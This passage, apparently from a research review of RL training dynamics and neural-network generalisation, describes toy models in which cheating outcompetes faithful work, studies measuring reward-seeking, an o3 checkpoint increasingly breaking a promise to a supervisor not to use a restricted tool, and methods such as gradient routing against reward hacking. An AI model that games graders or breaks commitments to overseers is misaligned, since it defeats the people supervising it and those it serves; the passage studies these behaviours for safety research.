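Real training estimates the update from a limited number of sampled answers, so one of two equally likely actions can gain a lead by chance. Suppose both good actions start with probability 0.2, and a batch of ten answers contains the first action three times, the second once and six failures. The sample proportions replace the probabilities in the formula, and the updates are again 0.18, 0.06 and −0.24. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started from the same balanced point came to favour different actions, and the results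 varied more with small batches and large steps.

### When the rarer action earns more

Geodesic also considered a model that can either attempt a task faithfully or cheat. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. The model can solve only 80% of the problems, so faithful attempts earn 0.8 on average, while cheating always works and earns 1.

If the probabilities are 0.3 for faithful work, 0.1 for cheating and 0.6 for failure, the average reward is 0.34. The update is 0.138 for faithful work and 0.066 for cheating, so faithful work grows faster at first despite its lower reward. Later, when failures have disappeared and the model works faithfully 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.82. The reward for faithful work is now slightly below average, so its update is −0.018, while the update for cheating is +0.018.

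In this model, training with tiny steps always ends at the action with the highest reward, so a good starting point delays cheating but doesn't prevent it. The delay can be long because the update for cheating is small when cheating is rare. If the model cheats once in a thousand attempts and otherwise works faithfully, the update is only about 0.0002. But with sampled updates, even an apparently safe starting point carries some risk, since the model may cheat a few times early on and be rewarded for it.

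The same calculation applies to a model's reasons for acting if the grader scores only the result. Geodesic simulated a model with one ineffective way of thinking and two effective ones, which it called aligned and misaligned. The two effective ways succeeded equally often in training but led to different behavior in new situations. Whichever of them was more common at the start came to dominate, and training performance did not reveal which one had. Such a model can come to depend on either way of thinking because training never separates them, as with the network whose two inputs always agreed.

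Geodesic says that none of this proves anything about language models. Each action in the toy model has its own score, whereas a language model's answers share weights, so strengthening one answer can strengthen or weaken another. It cites an experiment in which Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) produced similar dynamics in real language models, but they had first fine-tuned those models to have a chosen mixture of behaviours.

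### Varied training and reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is one behaviour that might spread this way. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and acts on that. A model can also earn high rewards without thinking about them, for example by learning a separate trick for each kind of task. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simulated model, examines when training would favour reward-seeking over such tricks.

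The model treats each attempt as either reasoning about reward or relying on a local skill. On a single task, reward-seeking can prevail over the local skill because it works better from the start or because it improves faster. Now suppose training covers many tasks, and an update on one task also has a tenth of its effect on every other task. A habit that every task rewards then grows $1 + 10 \times 0.1 = 2$ times as fast with 11 tasks as with one, and 11 times as fast with 101 tasks, while a trick that works on only one task gains nothing from the others.

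More varied training should therefore favour reward-seeking if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the local skills do. In the simplest version, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks are needed for it to prevail over the local skills, and the relationship is close to a power law.

That result depends on assumptions, several of which the essay calls unrealistic. For example, the essay assumes that an attempt is either entirely reward-seeking or not reward-seeking at all, and that getting better at a local skill never helps the reward-seeking path. A reader makes a more basic point in a comment, that arithmetic also carries over well and isn't reward-seeking. The argument favours general strategies, of which reward-seeking is only one.

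Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, goes further towards something researchers can test by introducing "trait selection decomposition", a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework leads to a similar prediction, that more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks when the amount of computation is fixed. Van der Weij and colleagues also checked the decomposition on real training runs across several RL set-ups and models. Correctly accounting for how a trait spread in one run is useful, but predicting which traits will spread in a new run also requires knowing how common and how well rewarded they will be.

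### Measuring dependence on the grader

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model acting to please its grader and one acting to help its user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing models' beliefs about the grader.

They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewarded one way of writing a loop in code while users preferred another. The second set reversed these preferences. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the measure as

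$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$, $G$ is what the grader prefers, and $D$ is what the other party prefers. Documents about a coding style may make the model use that style more, regardless of who they say likes it. Using two copies helps because this effect is present in both and should largely cancel out.

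To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please. The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The average gap was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 33 points for the unmodified version. The gap changed much less in a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, that had learned cheating less thoroughly.

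They then applied the method to checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that trained for capability, with no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish its task without it.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader said to reward finishing the task | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
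| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader also rose during the run, although the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the developer, so the rise is less likely to be explained by later checkpoints being more obedient in general or learning better from the invented documents.

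These results describe a trend in one training run. They don't show that varied tasks caused the trend, or that reward-seeking grew because the model already tended towards it. They also cover only the model's behaviour. The early model evidently knew what a grader was, and its actions later depended more on its beliefs about graders, which fits with RL increasing the use of something the model already represented. Showing that would require finding the internal feature and tracking its effect through the run.

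The trend may not be universal either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in too many ways for this result to show which part of o3's training caused the effect.

### Updates that are close to rank one

Another way to judge how much RL builds is to look at the change in the weights. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted each weight matrix before RL from the same matrix afterwards and split the difference into a sum of simple parts:

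$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

A matrix with only one such part has rank one. Given a state $h$, it adds $\sigma (v \cdot h)\, u$ to the output, so it reads only along the direction $v$ and writes only along the direction $u$. If $v = (1, 0)$, $u = (0, 1)$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the matrix adds $(0, 1)$ to the output for the state $(2, 7)$, and changing the 7 would not change this result.

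Cai and colleagues took the change that training made to each weight matrix, kept only its largest part, scaled that part up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the original model. Across 13 models and ten training algorithms, the resulting model kept on average 99.17% of the fully updated model's performance on reasoning tasks. That part also changed so steadily during training that they could predict the final update from early in a run, which made training up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping over 96% of the performance.

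The 99% figure makes the result sound slightly stronger than it is, because it measures the share of the final accuracy rather than the share of the improvement. If RL raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, a model with 99.17% of the final accuracy has 98% of the gain. If RL raises it from 75% to 80%, the same model has 87% of the gain. Some of the other parts also produced substantial improvements when the researchers added them alone. The largest part is therefore close to sufficient for the improvement, but it may not be necessary.

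Models trained to imitate written solutions or another model's outputs did not show this pattern. Recovering their improvement took many more parts than it did for models trained with RL. Their total weight changes were also 10 to 100 times as large, and their encodings of individual tokens changed noticeably, while RL barely changed these encodings. Whether later training mostly reuses features may therefore depend on the kind of training.

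Hong (2026) found in *Is One Layer Enough?* that training just one layer of a transformer with RL often recovered most of the improvement from training all of them, and sometimes exceeded it. The most useful layers to train were in the middle of the network. These results held across seven Qwen models, three RL algorithms, and mathematics, programming and agentic tasks.

When RL can change only one layer, earlier layers compute the same features as before, and later layers process the result with their old weights. Most of the improvement is therefore possible with features that largely existed already, plus whatever one layer can add. Ordinary RL, which can change every layer, may reach the improvement in a different way. A rank-one update also may not respond to an existing feature, because its input direction $v$ could have meant nothing in particular to the original model. Ruling that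 out would require comparing $v$ with the features the model had before RL.

### Redirecting reliance during fine-tuning

If fine-tuning tends to strengthen whichever existing feature helps, blocking an unwanted feature during training should push the model towards another solution. In the network with two inputs that always agree, suppose both weights start at zero and the first input is held at zero during training. The first weight gets no gradient and stays at zero, so the second rises to 1. Restoring the first input after training then has no effect on the output.

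Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They found directions in the activations that represented concepts they did not want the model to use, then removed those directions throughout fine-tuning. They left the training data unchanged and restored the directions afterwards. On data that normally causes emergent misalignment, the method cut misaligned answers by a factor of ten without making the model worse at the task it was trained on.

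The timing of the ablation seems to matter. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, the small study from December 2025, holding four features at zero worked during further fine-tuning but not in the finished model, which may already have had other ways to produce the same behaviour. That study lacked a control without ablation, so Casademunt and colleagues' results are the stronger evidence.

Blocking a feature doesn't undo reliance that already exists. If the first weight in the example starts at 0.3, it stays there while the second rises to 1, so the output is 30% too large when the first input returns.

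*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require finding the unwanted feature. A monitor flags answers that seem to cheat, and the updates from those answers can change only a set of extra parameters. Removing these parameters after training reduces or stops the cheating while keeping the improvement on the intended task.

The monitor in these experiments made systematic errors, so some cheating went unflagged. Penalising flagged answers taught the models to cheat in ways the monitor missed. The routing method avoids that incentive because the monitor has no effect on the reward. The method worked in RL with models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters. A similar effect appeared when Qwen3-32B learned from another model's transcripts that contained cheating. One possible reason the method can cope with missed cases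 is that once the extra parameters produce the cheating, building it into the main weights adds less reward, much as learning one feature can weaken the training signal for another.

### How far alignment training carries over

Emergent misalignment shows that a narrow set of examples can change behaviour very broadly. It would be convenient if good behaviour spread as easily.

Some results suggest that later training can reuse features that earlier training built. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting under pressure. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also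 helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that using RL to reward beneficial traits in realistic conversations improved behaviour well outside the training data, and that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in a December 2026 update on the team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

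These reports are easier to reconcile if how broadly training changes a model's behaviour depends on which features it strengthens. The toxic persona feature can affect answers on almost any subject, so training that strengthens it has broad effects. Training on cases that resemble a test could instead strengthen features that recognise such cases and would be inactive elsewhere. To give ethical advice, a model may have to use features that represent the reasons for a choice, and these could also be active when the model makes its own choices. This explanation of the Claude results is a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by comparing the models trained on advice with those trained on test-like cases, and ablating the features each kind of training strengthened.

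## Does reliance on a few features go with poor generalisation?

A network generalises if it does well on inputs that were not in its training data. Its performance on new data depends on which features it uses and whether they still predict the answer when conditions change. The number of features also seems to matter, because a network that depends on only a few would fail whenever one of them did. Most experiments have measured only one of these factors.

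### Removing units until the network fails

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers after shuffling a share of the training labels. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them. The researchers used a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer CNN for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet.

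After training, the researchers set increasing numbers of units to zero in random order, or whole channels in the CNNs, and measured accuracy on the training images. Accuracy on these images started near 100% for every network. They didn't use new images because no network can predict shuffled labels for them. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer units were zeroed than those trained on true labels, although more shuffling didn't always lead to a faster fall.

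Zeroing a unit tests only the direction along that unit. Morcos and colleagues also tested random directions by adding increasing amounts of noise to all units at once, scaled to each unit's normal variation. The memorising networks were again more fragile.

They also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst, so the result doesn't depend on shuffled labels.

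The area under the ablation curve sums up a network's robustness in one number. In a network trained on MNIST, this area began to shrink just as the training and test losses separated, which is when overfitting starts. During training, the area and the test loss had a rank correlation of −0.728. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with 96 combinations of settings, the area's correlation with test accuracy was 0.914. Choosing among 48 of these combinations by area alone found the best one 13% of the time and one of the best five 83% of the time. On average, the chosen network was about one percentage point less accurate than the best.

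### Fragile does not mean concentrated

Morcos and colleagues explain this fragility by saying that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so random damage is more likely to hit something the network needs. On that explanation, a fragile network would rely on more features rather than fewer, even though they call the fragility "reliance on single directions".

Suppose a network fails if it loses any one of $k$ essential units, and a researcher removes a tenth of all units at random. The network survives with probability of about $0.9^k$, which is 59% with 5 essential units but only 0.5% with 50. If each of the 50 had a spare that could replace it, the probability would rise to about 61%. A network may therefore be fragile because it relies on many units without backups, while one that relies on very few will usually survive random damage.

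So the experiment is good evidence that memorising networks are fragile, but not that they rely on just a few features. Morcos and Barrett (2018) describe the result better in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, as "networks which generalise better are harder to break".

Morcos and colleagues trained networks with dropout, randomly switching off 10%, 20% or 30% of units at each step. The trained networks tolerated losing about that share of their units, whether they had learned from true or shuffled labels. When more units were removed, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. A network that memorises may make just enough copies of its information to survive the dropout used in training.

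Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations using their mean and variance over the current batch, had a more general effect. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it consistently withstood more ablation than networks trained without it.

### Selective units and important units

Batch normalisation also made units less selective. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity by comparing a unit's average activation for its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average for all other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

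$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. One that is active only for cats scores 1.

A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. The correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablating the unit was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10. More selective units therefore tended to matter less on CIFAR-10, though nearly all of this trend came from the early layers.

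Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance to particular classes. In AlexNet, an early CNN, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing another unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 50 points for one class and doesn't affect the others, the average over 365 classes falls by just 0.14 points.

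For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, some large drops will occur by chance, so Zhou and colleagues ran a control. They rotated the layer's activation space at random, so that each new axis mixed all the units, and removed one of these axes at a time. This lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing a unit did. Single units therefore carried more information about particular classes than random directions did.

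Two of the original researchers replied in Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. They accepted that a unit's selectivity was related to the damage to the worst-hit class, but called the correlation, with a magnitude of about 0.22, relatively weak. Some highly selective units were critical to one class, but many were unimportant. The two sides agree on most of the facts. A unit with almost no effect on overall accuracy can be essential for one class, but selectivity does not reliably predict which units are.

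Zhou and colleagues' results also count against a simple link between spreading information across units and generalising well. Adding batch normalisation reduced how much removing a single unit could lower accuracy on a class, but overall accuracy stayed about the same. Adding dropout to the last convolutional layer reduced this effect much further, but overall accuracy was 2% lower. Units in the preceding layer also became more important to particular classes, so some of the concentration had only moved to that layer.

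### Training for more or less selectivity

Ablating a selective unit can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding average selectivity to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. Twenty networks were trained at each setting. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, setting $\alpha$ to −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to its original level. On CIFAR-10, a similar network lost about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

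Encouraging selectivity hurt at every strength they tried. At an $\alpha$ of 5, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet had dropped to about 25%.

The penalty could have merely moved class information from single units to combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective linear combination in each layer. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed.

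This is stronger evidence than the ablations, because the researchers changed selectivity and observed the effect on accuracy. But selectivity describes which inputs activate a unit, not how much the output depends on it. A network could rely on a few unselective units or on thousands of selective ones. Strongly pushing a network towards almost any property might also interfere with learning the task.

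### Grokking: from memorising to a few frequencies

Grokking is useful here because the same network first memorises and later generalises. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It trained on 30% of all pairs and soon got all of those right. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

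Like the clock-face networks described earlier, the finished network adds by rotating. Its score for a possible answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\right)$$

where $k$ takes only five values, the "key frequencies" 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every wave peaks at the right answer. With equal weights of 1, the right answer scores 5. An answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 from frequency 14 alone, which is almost as much as the right answer gets, but its total over all five waves is only 1.4.

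Nanda and colleagues used these frequencies to define two measures and calculated them for earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the network's output, which tests whether they are sufficient. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed, which tests whether the network depends on them there.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
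|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the middle phase, the network still answers its training pairs correctly but comes to rely on the key frequencies to do so. This change shows up in neither training loss nor test loss. Test loss drops only when the memorised part shrinks. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, since the rotating solution does the task with smaller weights. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other regularisation.

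The network that generalises relies on very few features. Removing every frequency except the key ones lowered its loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions that the readout uses for those frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73). Nanda and colleagues expected the memorised solution to spread over many frequencies instead. So on this task, better generalisation went with reliance on fewer features.

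The network still spreads each of these features over many units. Of its 512 MLP neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency, and 44 of those followed frequency 14. The network would therefore look much more concentrated if we counted features than if we counted units.

### Do the two losses work elsewhere?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) repeated the analysis on networks that learned other mathematical operations, called group operations. Restricted loss again started to fall before the networks generalised, and the method also worked when dropout replaced weight decay.

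In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) found that restricted loss gave much less warning on a simpler task. Their network had to decide whether two numbers had the same parity (both odd or both even). In four runs, test performance stayed at chance for thousands of epochs, but restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did.

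The network was still changing during that time. Lin and Wang raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored it. Early on, this had no consistent effect on when the network generalised. Later, stronger decay made it generalise sooner and weaker decay made it generalise later, in proportion to the change. This pattern appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%. The timing may not be typical, because they analysed only runs with a long delay and a sharp jump, and only 105 of 1,000 runs had both.

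Both losses also require a researcher to understand the finished mechanism and identify its key features before looking for them in earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely for grokking.

Memorised and generalising features may also be harder to separate in other models. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on data with some wrong answers. To answer a new question about who Adam's mentor has a crush on, a model must first work out who the mentor is. The model could memorise a wrong answer without this step, but the study found that memorised answers relied on it too.

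A memorising network can also contain useful features that it underuses, like the Collatz encoder, whose features a new decoder could use. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization During Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) edited the weights of memorising networks, which in many cases improved generalisation without further training.

### Wide reliance on shortcuts

Suppose a network tells cows from camels using some of 200 features, 100 describing the animal and 100 describing the background. In the training photographs, cows stand on grass and camels on sand, so every feature is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The network averages the features it uses and answers "cow" if the average is positive and "camel" if it is negative. If no features are left, it guesses. The table compares four such networks. The effective number of features is the entropy-based count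 introduced earlier.

| Features used | Effective number | Training accuracy with a random half of the 200 features removed | Accuracy when cows stand on sand and camels on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One animal feature | 1 | 75% on average | 100% |
| One background feature | 1 | 75% on average | 0% |
| All 100 animal features | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| All 100 background features | 100 | 100% | 0% |

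The first network relies on one feature and gets every new photograph right, while the last spreads its reliance as evenly as possible and survives heavy damage but gets them all wrong. No measure of how widely a network spreads its reliance could show which one generalises, because that depends on whether the features are shortcuts.

Relying on many features does help when they fail independently. If each feature were wrong on a random 10% of photographs, a network using one feature would be wrong on 10% of them, while a network averaging 100 features would almost never be wrong. Averaging background features doesn't help when the scene changes, because they all change together.

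Morcos and colleagues tested generalisation only on new images of the same kind as the training images, and left tests under changed conditions to later work. Their correlations could therefore be accurate but provide little evidence about shortcuts.

### Predicting accuracy under new conditions

Recent studies of changed conditions have mostly asked whether a network keeps using the same circuits. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tested 48 image classifiers on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. For each class, they extracted a circuit in every training style and calculated

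$$\text{alignment} = \text{average same-class similarity} - \text{average different-class similarity}$$

If circuits for the same class, such as "dog", have an average similarity of 0.8 across styles, and circuits for different classes have an average similarity of 0.3, the score is 0.5. A low score means that a class's circuit changes with the style or that different classes use similar circuits.

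The circuit score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the unfamiliar style, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on held-out images in the training styles and 0.58 for a standard measure of similarity between activations. On two larger benchmarks, the circuit score's correlations were 0.82 and 0.79. However, the score requires several training styles. With only one, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52.

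The comparison also included sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Sharpness is the measure in this study most closely related to the one Morcos and colleagues used, because they had linked low sharpness to robustness against ablation. Its correlation was only 0.14, which is indirect evidence that robustness to ablation may not predict robustness to new conditions.

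Banerjee and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a network with perfect accuracy in every style must preserve its circuits. To predict accuracy from circuits, they need the reverse, that preserved circuits lead to high accuracy, and they support this only with the correlation itself. A shortcut that worked in all three training styles could also produce stable circuits. The score also doesn't measure how many components a network relies on, since both large and small circuits can be stable.

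In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) developed other circuit-based measures for image transformers. One of these measures tracks how circuits shift after deployment. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison, it had a correlation of 0.98 on PACS but 0.70 on the largest benchmark. It uses unlabelled images from the new conditions, so it can monitor a model in use but can't rank models before such images exist. In *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise define generalisation by how much a network's internal pattern of decisions changes between training and test data.

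Nguyen and Cheung (2026), in *Dissecting Representation Structure in Vision Transformers*, come closer to measuring concentration. They report that the entropy of a transformer's features is a reliable indicator of generalisation. But entropy describes how information is distributed in the activations, and the network may not use all of that information. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* also favours measuring the whole system, arguing that explanations built from features and circuits often give little warning of failure.

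### Few direct tests in language models

Few studies directly test whether models that rely on fewer features generalise worse. None from 2025 or 2026 seems to have ranked language models by how few features they rely on and compared that ranking with their accuracy on new data. The neuron counts for models of different sizes can't replace such a test, because larger models also differ in many other ways. The available studies mostly show that a model can rely on a few features and still perform well.

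In the most extreme case, reported in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking three particular neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, or seven in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, ruined the models' ability to predict text. The same neurons were critical in other versions of each model, including versions without instruction training. These are capable models, so depending heavily on a few neurons doesn't prevent good generalisation. The other neurons may still be important, because the experiment tested whether these few were necessary, not whether they were sufficient. Removing 1% of neurons at random would usually miss this weakness, because it would spare all three of Qwen's critical neurons 97% of the time.

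*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that parallel the bed unit. The study selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores for language tasks and replaced their activations with misleading ones. Accuracy fell by 19.6 points on those tasks and by 0.4 points on tasks from other domains. Replacing activations with zero or the mean also did more damage within a domain than across domains.

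Recall of memorised text can also depend on very few components. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that intervening on a single attention head removed memorisation in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) found circuits of 14 and 141 connections (0.04% and 0.43% of the model) for two tasks involving memorised text. It suggests that a small circuit may trigger recall of text that the model stores much more widely. Small circuits therefore occur both in networks that have learned a general rule, as in grokking, and in models reciting text.

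Researchers have run only mild tests of whether a language model's reliance on particular features survives a change of conditions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablated single features on the name task, then repeated the test with different places and objects in the sentences. Ablation reduced the right name's advantage by an average of 0.89 with the original words and 0.79 with the new ones. Although the average changed little, some features mattered more after the change and others less.
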